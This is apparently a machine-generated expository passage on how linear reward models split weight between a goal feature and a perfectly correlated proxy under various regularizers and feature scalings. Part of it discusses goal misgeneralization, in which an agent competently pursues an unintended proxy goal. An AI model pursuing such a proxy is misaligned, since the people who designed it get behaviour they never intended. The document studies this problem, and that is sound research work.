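# How a linear reward model divides weight between a goal and a proxy that always occur together

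## Why training data cannot tell a goal from a proxy that always occurs with it

A reward model takes a description of a situation and returns a number, which is higher for situations that a designer wants an artificial agent to bring about. Designers use reward models when they cannot write the reward by hand. They collect human judgments of example situations, fit the model to those examples, and then train an agent to seek situations that the model scores highly. The simplest kind is the linear reward model, which multiplies each measured property of a situation by a learned number and adds the results. It is simple enough to work out on paper what happens when two properties always occur together in the examples and the designer cares about only one of them.

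Suppose a designer wants an agent that collects coins. The agent moves through rooms and earns a score of 1 for each coin it reaches. In every training room, each coin lies on a red tile because whoever built the rooms happened to put one there. The designer doesn't care about the tiles. Later the agent will encounter coins on bare floor and empty red tiles, and the question is what the learned reward will be in each case.

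Two numbers, called features, describe each outcome. The goal feature g is the number of coins the agent reaches. The proxy feature p is the area of red tile it reaches, in some unit. In training the two show perfect correlation, meaning that p is the same fixed multiple of g in every example. That multiple is the scale s, the area of red tile that comes with one coin. The linear reward model estimates the reward as

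r = w_g g + w_p p

where w_g and w_p are the weights, one for each feature. With w_g = 3 and w_p = 0.5, for instance, an outcome with two coins and two units of tile gets a reward of 7.

Fitting the model means choosing the weights so that its estimates match the recorded scores. The usual measure of mismatch is the squared error: take the difference between estimate and score for each example, square it, and add up the squares. Here every score equals g and every p equals s g, so the estimate for an example is (w_g + s w_p) g, and the total squared error comes to

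(w_g + s w_p − 1)² × (the sum of g² over all examples).

As long as at least one example contains a coin, the second factor is positive, and the error is zero exactly when

w_g + s w_p = 1.

This is one equation in two unknowns. Its solutions form a straight line in the plane of possible weights, and every point on that line fits the training data perfectly. With s = 1, four of those points look like this:

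| Weights (w_g, w_p) | Coin on a tile (training) | Coin without a tile | Tile without a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |

All four weight vectors have zero training error. The designer intended (1, 0). The weights (0, 1) reward red tiles and give coins no value. Minimum-norm fitting produces (0.5, 0.5) when s = 1. The last row gives coins too much weight and tiles a negative weight, and these two errors cancel whenever a coin and a tile occur together.

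### The unconstrained direction

Moving from one point on the line to another means raising w_g by s and lowering w_p by 1, or making some multiple of that change. On an example with g coins, raising w_g adds s g to the estimate and lowering w_p subtracts s g, so every training estimate stays the same. This change of weights, (s, −1), is the unconstrained direction. When s = 1, it trades one unit of tile weight for one unit of coin weight.

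More data of the same kind cannot separate the two weights. A room with one coin gives the equation w_g + s w_p = 1, and a room with five coins gives the same equation multiplied by five, so additional rooms add no new constraint. If the scores are noisy, so that a coin sometimes earns 0.9 and sometimes 1.1, a larger sample narrows down the combined weight w_g + s w_p, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples. But the uncertainty along the unconstrained direction stays infinite at every sample size. Holding back some rooms as a test set doesn't help either, because every pair of weights that satisfies the equation scores perfectly on those rooms too.

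Statisticians call this problem perfect multicollinearity. The textbook formula for least-squares weights requires inverting a matrix, which in this example is a positive number times the matrix with rows (1, s) and (s, s²). Its determinant is s² − s² = 0, so it has no inverse and the formula cannot be used. Adding one room with a coin on bare floor and a recorded score of 1 would fix this, since it would force w_g = 1 and hence w_p = 0, but by assumption the training set contains no such room.

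### Where the fitting weights agree

The same reasoning works for any number of features. Each training example is a vector x of feature values. If two sets of weights w and w′ both fit every example exactly, then (w − w′) · x = 0 for every example, and therefore for any sum of multiples of the examples. These sums make up the span of the training examples, so all weights that fit the data give the same reward to any situation in the span.

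Sets of weights that fit the training data can disagree without limit about a situation outside the span of the training examples. Such a situation has a nonzero component u that is orthogonal to every training example. Adding t times u to a fitting set of weights leaves every training estimate unchanged but changes the estimate for the new situation by t times the squared length of u. Since t can be any number, the new estimate can take any value. With d features and training examples that span k dimensions, the weights can change in d − k independent directions without affecting any training estimate.

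The span is often much larger than the training set, so novelty alone does not indicate a problem. Even if no training room held fifty coins on fifty tiles, all four rows of the table give such a room a reward of 50. A single coin without its tile is a much smaller change, but it falls outside the span.

*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) gives a recent instance of the rule in control theory, where the task is to infer a controller's objective from its actions. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and then plans again. Its dynamics are linear and its costs quadratic, so the first action is a linear function of the current state plus a constant. The paper proves that all objectives that reproduce the observed actions also predict the same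 action at every state in the affine hull of the observed states (the line through two points, the plane through three, and so on). If the costs have no linear terms, the constant is zero and the objectives agree on the full span of the observed states. A new observation inside the region of agreement adds no information about the objective. Outside it, the prediction error is at most the state's distance from the region times a measure of how much the two candidate controllers differ.

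The linear reward model obeys a bound of the same form. When s = 1, a coin without a tile, (1, 0), lies about 0.71 from the line of training situations, and the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie about 1.41 apart. The product of these distances is 1, which is exactly the difference between the rewards the two sets of weights give that coin. Ambiguous weights matter only if they lead to different predictions in some situation of interest. Jin and colleagues show that when only the linear cost terms are unknown, no amount of data recovers them all, yet every candidate objective predicts the right action everywhere.

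### Scores, comparisons and behavior

So far the training data have been scores, one number per situation. Human raters often score inconsistently, and most reward models for language models learn instead from comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses and picks the better one. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes this setting with a linear reward model whose features come from a language model with its last layer removed. According to *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), linear rewards are a standard, tractable baseline in the theory of learning from preferences.

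The Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption about raters, makes the probability of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in reward, r(A) − r(B). For two coin rooms, that difference is (w_g + s w_p) times the difference in the number of coins, so comparisons constrain only the combined weight and leave the same direction unconstrained as before. The span rule also applies to comparisons, with feature differences in place of features. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) proves that comparisons identify the weights if and only if the differences between compared items span the whole feature space. The convergence guarantee of Zhu and colleagues is consistent with this, because it measures error in the weights using a measure of length built from the observed feature differences, which gives an unconstrained direction a length of zero.

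Comparisons carry less information than scores in two ways. First, the combined weight is no longer fixed at 1. The data determine it only through how often raters disagree, and if raters always pick the room with more coins, a larger combined weight always fits better. Second, anything that two compared situations share cancels out. For example, if every room has one spare red tile that the agent always crosses, rooms without a coin have features (0, 1) and rooms with one coin have (1, 2). Scores of 0 and 1 for these rooms force w_p = 0 and w_g = 1, provided the model has no free constant term. Comparisons between them involve only the difference (1, 1), so every way of dividing the same combined weight between w_g and w_p fits equally well.

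Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, point out that comparisons fix the reward only up to an added constant for each prompt, and they analyze only the directions in which some possible comparison could reveal a difference. The added constant is harmless because it never changes which response to a given prompt scores highest, whereas shifting weight between the coin and the tile can.

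Two findings support the claim that more of the same preference data does not stop a model from relying on spurious features. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, build on an earlier theorem that a model trained on comparisons can keep relying on such features even with unlimited data, because the reliance comes from averages and correlations in the training distribution. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports experiments with 200 to 2,000 comparisons in which standard methods soon stop improving, which the paper attributes to a growing reliance on spurious features. However, the setting that Moya and colleagues analyze differs from perfect correlation because it has a unique best set of weights, so more data lead to a definite amount of reliance on the proxy. Under perfect correlation, even unlimited data do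 not determine that amount.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning differs from both reward models because it learns a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. The training algorithm lets the agent act, gives it reward, and adjusts its parameters so that actions that lead to more reward become more frequent. The reward can be exactly right, 1 per coin and nothing for tiles, and training need not involve a learned reward model. An observer can watch the agent in new rooms and ask which w_g and w_p would account for its choices, but those weights would only describe its behavior, so the linear model applies to the agent only by analogy.

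The analogy is loose in at least one respect. A model that fits the scores must satisfy w_g + s w_p = 1. An agent that maximized w_g g + w_p p would head for the coins in the training rooms whenever w_g + s w_p > 0, so perfect training behavior is compatible with a half-plane of weights.

There is some evidence that weights can usefully describe an agent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects of a given shape and color in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. Although the training objective did not require the choices to be orderly, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. They also modeled the choices with a handful of latent weights. These were small agents in toy mazes, so the result does not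 show that such descriptions work in general.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. An example would be an agent that, in a new room, walks skillfully past a coin on bare floor to reach an empty red tile. If the agent got stuck against a wall instead, that would be a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralization.

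*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in games such as CoinRun. It distinguishes the intended objective, which the reward expresses, from the behavioral objective, which the agent appears to optimize. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) states that its definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes the behavioral objective from an objective that a system actually uses in its computations, and notes that even a bottle cap has a trivial behavioral objective. The paper also gives an example with the same structure as the coin and the tile. If all doors in training are red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. The two objectives lead to different behavior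 only when the agent meets a blue door.

Just as every point on the line of fitting weights matches the linear model's training data, several goals can call for the same behavior when an agent is trained. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a training level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Every room with its coins on red tiles is such a level, and these levels never give a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally. In a related lemma, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training but diverge badly elsewhere, a training method that could return any agent that is optimal in training may return one that pursues the wrong goal.

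The lemma shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is. It assumes a training method that favors none of the agents that do equally well, but actual methods favor some over others, even if nobody designed them to. Langosco and colleagues therefore expect the outcome to depend mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, that is, on what these favor when several agents fit the data equally well. For the linear reward model, one can calculate what a given fitting method favors.

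## How minimum-norm and ridge solutions divide the weight

Every point on the line w_g + s w_p = 1 fits the coin rooms perfectly, so a fitting method needs another rule to choose one. The most common rule is to prefer small weights. In its pure form, it gives the minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length, the square root of w_g² + w_p². Gradient descent started from zero weights reaches the same solution, so this preference can affect the result even when nobody chose it. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, describe a similar dependence on inductive bias in large image classifiers.

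Throughout this section the coin and the tile have equal scale, s = 1. Unequal scales lead to an unequal division.

### The point nearest the origin

With w_g on the horizontal axis and w_p on the vertical axis, the fitting weights form a line through (0, 1) and (1, 0). The length of a weight vector is its distance from the origin, so the minimum-norm solution is the point on the line nearest the origin. The shortest path from the origin to the line meets it at a right angle. Since the line runs along the unconstrained direction (1, −1), this path runs along (1, 1), where the two weights are equal. It meets the line at (0.5, 0.5), which is about 0.71 from the origin, while the intended weights (1, 0) are at a distance of 1.

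The algebra gives the same answer. Put w_p = 1 − w_g into the squared length:

w_g² + (1 − w_g)² = 2(w_g − 0.5)² + 0.5.

The right-hand side is smallest when w_g = 0.5, where the squared length is 0.5. The squared length is 1 for (1, 0) or (0, 1) and 5 for (2, −1).

Splitting the weight evenly gives a smaller sum of squares because halving a weight divides its square by four. Two weights of 0.5 have squares that sum to 0.5, while a single weight of 1 has a square of 1. Suppose the weights start at (1, 0) and 0.1 moves from the coin to the tile. The square of the coin's weight falls from 1 to 0.81, and the square of the tile's weight rises from 0 to 0.01. Each further transfer reduces the sum by less, and once the weights are equal, no transfer reduces it.

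The argument extends to any number of features. van Wieringen (2015), in *Lecture notes on ridge regression*, writes every least-squares solution as one particular solution plus a step in an unconstrained direction. For the coin rooms this is

(w_g, w_p) = (0.5, 0.5) + t (1, −1),

where t can be any number. The two parts are at right angles, so the squared length is 0.5 + 2t². Setting t = 0.5 gives the intended weights and t = 1.5 gives (2, −1). Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, shows that the minimum-norm solution is the one that sets the second part to zero. What remains is a sum of multiples of the training examples. Every coin room contains coin and tile in equal amounts, so any such sum has equal weights.

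This also explains how the minimum-norm solution rewards unfamiliar situations. A coin on bare floor, (1, 0), is the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which lies in the span of the training rooms, and (0.5, −0.5), which is orthogonal to them. The minimum-norm weights give the first part its training reward of 0.5 and the second part zero. An empty tile has the same first part, so it gets the same reward.

### The ridge penalty

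Designers often add a ridge penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and minimize the total of misfit and penalty rather than require an exact fit. The statisticians Hoerl and Kennard proposed this in 1970 to handle collinear features, which produce a matrix that has no inverse.

Suppose the average of g² over the training rooms is 1, and take half the squared error averaged over rooms as the misfit. The loss is then

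(1/2)(w_g + w_p − 1)² + (λ/2)(w_g² + w_p²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero:

(w_g + w_p − 1) + λ w_g = 0
(w_g + w_p − 1) + λ w_p = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves λ(w_g − w_p) = 0, so for any positive λ the weights are equal. Putting w_g = w_p back into either equation gives

w_g = w_p = 1/(2 + λ).

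The goal's share, a, is the fraction of the learned reward that the coin contributes when coin and tile occur together as in training. With equal scales it is w_g/(w_g + w_p), and the penalty has no influence on it:

| λ | Each weight | Combined weight | Goal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.498 | 0.995 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.476 | 0.952 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 50% |

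When λ = 0, the subtraction gives only 0 = 0, and every point on the line is again a solution. Any positive λ gives a single solution, which approaches the minimum-norm solution as λ shrinks toward zero. The ridge penalty adds λ to each diagonal entry of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which raises its determinant from 0 to λ(2 + λ).

Adding more rooms doesn't change the equal split either. If the designer sums the squared errors over n rooms instead of averaging them, each weight becomes n/(2n + λ), so a larger n only brings the combined weight closer to 1.

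Hastie notes that identical variables always get identical ridge coefficients, and adds that these sum to the coefficient one variable would get alone. The claim about the sum is exact only in the limit as the penalty goes to zero. At λ = 1, the coin gets a weight of 0.5 as the only feature, whereas the coin and tile together get 0.667. The penalty on a combined weight T is proportional to T² with one feature and T²/2 when two features share the weight equally, so adding a duplicate halves the effective penalty.

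Hastie also describes a way to run ridge regression with ordinary least-squares software, which shows why the weight splits equally. For each feature, the analyst adds one made-up example with that feature set to √λ, all the others set to 0, and a score of 0. If the only real room has one coin on one tile, the analyst adds a room with √λ of coin on bare floor and a room with √λ of empty tile, both with a score of 0. Their squared errors, λ w_g² and λ w_p², add up to the ridge penalty. These rooms are separating examples, in which coin and tile do not keep their usual ratio. The designer would agree with the score of 0 for the empty tile but not for the bare coin. The penalty still pulls both weights toward zero with equal force.

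Dropout, a common technique for training neural networks, has a similar effect. It sets randomly chosen inputs or internal activations to zero during training and scales up the rest, so the remaining ones have to compensate for the missing ones. For linear regression with features of equal scale, Hastie shows that the expected result is a ridge solution. In the coin rooms, dropping each feature half the time corresponds to λ = 1 and gives each feature a weight of one third.

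A ridge penalty can also spread weight to a spurious feature when the two features are imperfectly correlated and the data are enough to distinguish them. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that unpenalized least squares does not on average rely on the spurious feature in this case, and that adding a ridge penalty can introduce such reliance.

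### More than one proxy

A real training environment may contain many properties that always accompany the goal. Suppose each coin lies on a red tile, under a lamp and beside a potted plant, and so on for k proxies in all, each with the same scale as the coin. The data now require only that

w_g + w_1 + w_2 + … + w_k = 1.

Subtracting the equations in pairs, as before, shows that all k + 1 weights are equal. The minimum-norm solution gives each feature 1/(k + 1), and a ridge penalty gives each 1/(k + 1 + λ). Either way the goal's share is

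a = 1/(k + 1).

The goal gets half of the reward when there is one proxy, a quarter when there are three, and a tenth when there are nine. With nine proxies, each has the same weight as the goal, 0.1, so a situation with all nine and no coin gets a reward of 0.9, while a coin without any of them gets 0.1. A preference for small weights also counts more against the intended weights as proxies are added, because their squared length stays at 1 while that of the minimum-norm solution falls to 1/(k + 1) with k proxies, or 0.1 with nine.

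The size of k in practice is hard to estimate. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post on learning from preferences, models an AI's utility as a weighted sum of features and suggests that the features correlated with true value could be too numerous to list. In the post's test case, a language model recommends hotels, and the irrelevant features include street number, lobby size and number of employees. The formula 1/(k + 1) covers only some of the correlated features, because k counts only proxies that the reward model represents as features and that keep a fixed ratio to the goal in every training example.

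### The lasso

The equal split depends on squaring the weights. The lasso instead penalizes the sum of their absolute values, |w_g| + |w_p|. On the line of fitting weights, this sum is 1 at (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), but 3 at (2, −1). So the lasso excludes weights of opposite sign but gives the same penalty to every division in which both weights are zero or positive. In the plane of weights, the points of equal ridge penalty form a circle that touches the line at one point, while the points of equal lasso penalty form a diamond with one side along the line.

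Minimizing the misfit plus a penalty of λ(|w_g| + |w_p|), with λ below 1, fixes the combined weight at 1 − λ but not how it is divided. The division depends on the algorithm. One popular algorithm starts from zero and adjusts one weight at a time. When λ = 0.1, it raises the weight of whichever feature comes first to 0.9, after which changing the other weight brings no improvement. The result is (0.9, 0) if the coin is the first column of the data and (0, 0.9) if the tile is.

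Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, regard this behavior as a defect. They work with gene data, where many genes in the same biological pathway rise and fall together, and they want a method that selects the whole group. They call this the grouping effect and require that, in the extreme case, identical variables get identical coefficients. They prove that strictly convex penalties have this property and that the lasso doesn't. To see why strict convexity is enough, suppose the best weights were (0.7, 0.3). Swapping them gives (0.3, 0.7), which fits equally well and has the same penalty. The average of the two, (0.5, 0.5), also fits equally well, but strict convexity gives it a lower penalty, so (0.7, 0.3) could not have been best.

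The elastic net adds a ridge term to the lasso penalty, which restores the equal split however small the ridge term is. This grouping is an improvement for a gene study, but it is a problem for a designer who wants an agent to pursue only coins, because the tile always gets a share of the weight.

A penalty that favors putting all the weight on one feature would not reliably help this designer either. If the penalty is the sum of the square roots of the weights, it is 1 for (1, 0) and 1.41 for (0.5, 0.5), so it does favor (1, 0) over the equal split. But it is also 1 for (0, 1). With s = 1, the coin and tile columns are identical, so swapping them leaves the training set unchanged. A method that treats the columns alike can therefore return an equal split or a tie between two solutions with the weights swapped, but it cannot single out the coin.

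The exchange argument above also relies on this symmetry, because it assumes that exchanging the weights leaves the penalty unchanged. Under the asymmetric penalty w_g² + 4w_p², which is also strictly convex, the fit with the smallest penalty has w_g = 0.8 and w_p = 0.2. The designer must already know which feature is the proxy to choose such a penalty.

### The Bayesian reading

Ridge regression also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that before seeing any rooms, an analyst believes the weights are independent draws from the same normal distribution, with mean 0, and that the scores contain normally distributed noise. The analyst's belief about the weights is the prior. Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give the posterior, which is the distribution of the weights given the scores. Hastie points out that the posterior mean is the ridge solution, with λ equal to the noise variance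 divided by the prior variance when the squared errors are summed over rooms.

The posterior is easiest to describe using the sum w_g + w_p and the difference w_g − w_p. With a prior variance of 1 for each weight, the sum and the difference are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 2. The scores depend only on the sum, so as the number of rooms grows, the posterior for the sum narrows around 1, while the difference keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 2. Since w_g is half the sum plus half the difference, its posterior approaches a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. Even unlimited data would reduce the standard deviation of w_g only from 1 to about 0.71, leaving a 95% interval for the coin's weight of about −0.9 to 1.9.

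Poirier (1998) states the general rule in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*. When the data cannot determine all the parameters, a Bayesian analysis is always possible if the prior is a proper probability distribution, but for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. In the coin rooms, w_g − w_p is such a quantity.

The equal split (0.5, 0.5) is therefore the center of a very wide distribution. In the limit of unlimited data, the intended weights (1, 0) and the weights (0, 1) each have 78% of the probability density of the equal split, and even (2, −1) has about 11%.

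The equal split also doesn't mean that both features probably matter. Consider an analyst who is certain that the scores depend on only one of the two features and gives each a 50% chance. Both hypotheses make the data equally probable, so the chances stay at 50% however many rooms the analyst sees. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is again (0.5, 0.5), although this analyst gives the weights (0.5, 0.5) zero probability. If the analyst had started with a 90% chance that the scores depend on coins, the average would be (0.9, 0.1) with the same data.

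Under the equal prior, it is rational to value a bare coin at 0.5, the correct average over the weightings consistent with the scores. But the designer's beliefs are not symmetric, because the designer knows that tiles are worthless. Neither the scores nor the prior includes that knowledge.

A list of fitted weights doesn't show any of this. In ordinary regression, features that nearly duplicate each other at least produce large standard errors, which serve as a warning. In van Wieringen's example from breast cancer data, two of four measurements of a gene have a correlation of 0.91, and the standard errors of their coefficients are roughly four to six times those of the other two. A ridge fit to the coin rooms returns two stable, equal weights, which someone could easily misread as showing that the raters value tiles as much as coins.

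Zou and Hastie identify the lasso solution with the most probable weights under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. This prior is constant along the line of fitting weights between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no single division is most probable. The posterior mean is still (0.5, 0.5), by symmetry.

### Comparisons and the maximum margin

When raters compare rooms instead of scoring them, the logistic loss replaces the squared error. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows this for Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If the model scores responses by a weighted sum of features, the method reduces to logistic regression on the feature differences between the preferred and the rejected response.

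Suppose the preferred room always has exactly one more coin, and so one more tile. The feature difference is (1, 1), and the loss for each comparison is

log(1 + e^(−T)), where T = w_g + w_p.

The loss falls from 0.31 at T = 1, where the model gives the preferred room a 73% chance of winning, to 0.007 at T = 5, so the weights grow without limit if nothing penalizes them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that in such cases only the direction of the weight vector has a meaningful limit. The direction is enough for the coin model, because it determines the ratio of the weights and therefore the goal's share.

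*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that under gradient descent this direction converges to the maximum-margin direction. The margin of a comparison is the reward of the preferred item minus the reward of the rejected one. The maximum-margin direction is the weight vector of length 1 that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The direction (1, 0) gives every comparison a margin of 1, while (0.71, 0.71) gives a margin of 1.41, the largest possible, so the ratio is again one to one.

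The maximum-margin solution agrees with the minimum-norm solution because the shortest vector that meets the margin condition is the same in both cases. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) defines the maximum-margin classifier as the smallest weights for which every margin is at least 1. In the coin rooms, this is the shortest vector with w_g + w_p ≥ 1. The vectors that satisfy this condition fill a half-plane, and the one nearest the origin is on its edge, the line w_g + w_p = 1, at (0.5, 0.5). Pairs of rooms that differ by several coins have larger margins, so the pairs that differ by one coin still determine the answer. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues divide each margin into a part from the core features and a part from the spurious ones, and only the core part reflects the preference. The tile is the spurious feature here,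 and with equal weights it supplies half of every margin.

A ridge penalty keeps the weights finite. Adding (λ/2)(w_g² + w_p²) to the logistic loss and setting the derivatives to zero gives

λ w_g = λ w_p = 1/(1 + e^T),

so the weights are equal once more. Each is about 0.34 when λ = 1, 1.06 when λ = 0.1 and 1.96 when λ = 0.01.

The combined weight also stays finite when raters sometimes disagree. If they pick the room with the extra coin 73% of the time, the best fit has T close to 1, so the best-fitting weights again lie on the line w_g + w_p = 1, with the same minimum-norm point. The ridge-penalized method that Moya and colleagues analyze penalizes the distance between the learned weights and those of a reference model, usually the model before preference training. Training then changes the two weights by equal amounts, so the final weights are equal only if the reference weights were.

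## How the scale and choice of features change the division

The coin and the tile split the weight equally because they had the same scale, which depended on the unit used to measure the tiles. If each coin instead comes with s units of tile, the weights that fit the data satisfy w_g + s w_p = 1, and the designer still chooses the pair with the smallest sum of squares.

### The scale formula

The minimum-norm solution is a sum of multiples of the training examples, and the features of every coin room are a multiple of (1, s). The weights are therefore some multiple c of (1, s). Putting w_g = c and w_p = cs into the equation gives c(1 + s²) = 1, so

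(w_g, w_p) = (1, s)/(1 + s²).

When a coin and its tile occur together, the coin contributes w_g and the tile contributes s w_p. The two contributions add up to 1, so they are also the shares:

goal's share: a = 1/(1 + s²)
proxy's share: 1 − a = s²/(1 + s²).

| Scale s | w_g | w_p | Goal's share | Proxy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% | 80% |
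| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10% | 90% |

At s = 3, a coin on bare floor gets a reward of 0.1, and an empty tile of the usual size gets 0.9. A feature's share is its weight multiplied by its usual size, so the weight alone can be misleading. The tile's weight w_p is lower at s = 3 than at s = 1, even though its share is much higher.

Scale enters the formula squared because it has two effects. First, it changes how much each unit of weight on the tile adds to the training reward. When s = 3, adding 0.01 to w_g raises the training reward for one coin by 0.01, while adding 0.01 to w_p raises it by 0.03. The sum of squares is therefore smallest when w_p is s times w_g. Second, w_p multiplies a feature that is s times larger, so the tile contributes s² times as much as the coin. The power of two comes from Euclidean length, and other norms divide the weight differently. A ridge penalty changes the weights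 to (1, s)/(1 + s² + λ) but does not change the shares.

Changing a feature's units can change the learned reward even when the rooms and scores stay the same. If each tile covers one square meter and the designer records its area in square meters, then s = 1 and the coin gets half the reward. If the designer records the area in square feet, s is about 10.8 and the coin's share falls below 1%.

With several proxies of scales s_1, …, s_k, the goal's share is 1/(1 + s_1² + … + s_k²). One proxy of scale 3 therefore gets as large a share of the reward as nine proxies of scale 1 combined. Similarly, recording the tile in nine identical columns has the same effect as recording it once at three times the size.

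### Standardizing the features

Statisticians usually deal with arbitrary units by standardizing, which means subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the coin rooms, p is always s times g, so its standard deviation is s times as large. After standardizing, the two columns are identical and the shares are 50% each, whatever the value of s. Dividing each feature by its largest value or by its range would have the same effect.

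Standardizing makes the division independent of units, but it imposes an equal split, which the designer has no reason to want either. When features are not multiples of one another, the method of rescaling also matters. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, fitted the lasso to four public datasets after standardizing the features and again after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. On one dataset, the five features with the largest coefficients under standardization all got coefficients of zero under the other method.

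Larsson and Wallin also derive how a ridge penalty treats a feature that is either present or absent. Suppose such a feature is uncorrelated with the others and has a true coefficient of 1, and the data contain 100 noiseless examples. With λ = 10 and no rescaling, their formula gives an estimate of 0.71 if the feature is present in half of the examples but only 0.32 if it is present in 5% of them. Dividing the feature by its standard deviation raises both estimates to 0.91, although it makes the estimates more variable when the data contain noise. Larsson and Wallin conclude that normalization is part of the model and not just a step in preparing the data.

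### The same rooms in other coordinates

Rescaling is only one way to describe the same rooms differently. Let s = 1 again, and suppose the designer records the number of coins, g, and the excess of tile over coins, p − g. These two numbers contain exactly the same information as g and p. The model is now

r = v_1 g + v_2 (p − g).

In training, p − g is always zero, so the data fix v_1 at 1 and do not constrain v_2. The minimum-norm solution sets v_2 = 0, so the learned reward is exactly g. A coin on bare floor gets 1 and an empty tile gets 0, as the designer intended.

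Someone else could record the same rooms as p and g − p. The second feature is again always zero in training, so by the same reasoning the learned reward is exactly p. An empty tile now gets a reward of 1 and a bare coin gets 0.

| Recorded features | Learned reward | Coin without a tile | Tile without a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| g and p | 0.5g + 0.5p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| g and p − g | g | 1 | 0 |
| p and g − p | p | 0 | 1 |
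| g and p − 2g | 1.5g − 0.5p | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the second feature equals −g in training. The minimum-norm solution gives it a weight of −0.5, which penalizes tiles. Depending on the choice of coordinates, minimum-norm fitting can return any point on the line of weights that fit the training data.

The results differ because the length of a weight vector depends on the coordinates. Multiplying out v_1 g + v_2 (p − g) shows that v_2 = w_p and v_1 = w_g + w_p, so the squared length in the new coordinates is (w_g + w_p)² + w_p². The data fix the first term at 1, so minimizing the length sets w_p, the weight on tiles, to zero. Rotating the coordinates does not change the division, because rotation preserves Euclidean length. Standardizing the features does not determine which coordinates are right, because p − g has a standard deviation of zero in training and cannot be divided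 by it.

The even split of weight therefore depends on how the rooms are represented. It holds when the features are g and p at equal scale and fails for other descriptions of the same rooms. Recording p − g, like using the asymmetric penalty w_g² + 4w_p², helps only a designer who already knows which feature is the proxy.

A more general form of the rule doesn't mention individual weights at all. Write φ(x) for the list of numbers that represents situation x, and let x₀ be a room with one coin on its tile. The minimum-norm weights are a multiple of φ(x₀), so the reward for a new situation x is

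r(x) = φ(x) · φ(x₀) / |φ(x₀)|².

The reward depends on how much the new situation's representation overlaps with that of the training room. With features (g, p) and the proxy scaled by 3, the training room is (1, 3), a bare coin is (1, 0) and an empty tile is (0, 3). The overlaps are 1 for the coin and 9 for the tile, out of a total of 10, so the reward is 10% for the coin and 90% for the tile. The formula also applies when a neural network computes φ and only the final layer of weights is fitted. The rewards for a bare coin and an empty tile then need not add up to 1, because the network's representation of the two together may not be the sum of its representations of each.

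### Size and contrast in a learned representation

A reward model for language or images gets its features from a network, so nobody labels them "coins" or "tiles" or chooses their scales. Researchers who study image classifiers have looked for the properties that have the same effect as s. They usually call the goal feature the core or stable feature and the proxy the shortcut or spurious feature.

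In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated datasets with a goal feature that indicated the correct class 90% of the time and a proxy whose predictivity they varied. They multiplied each feature by an amplification factor, added the two along random directions in a 100-dimensional input, and trained networks on 3,200 examples. They compared each network's reliance on the proxy with that of the statistically optimal classifier, and called the difference shortcut bias. It ranges from −1 to 1.

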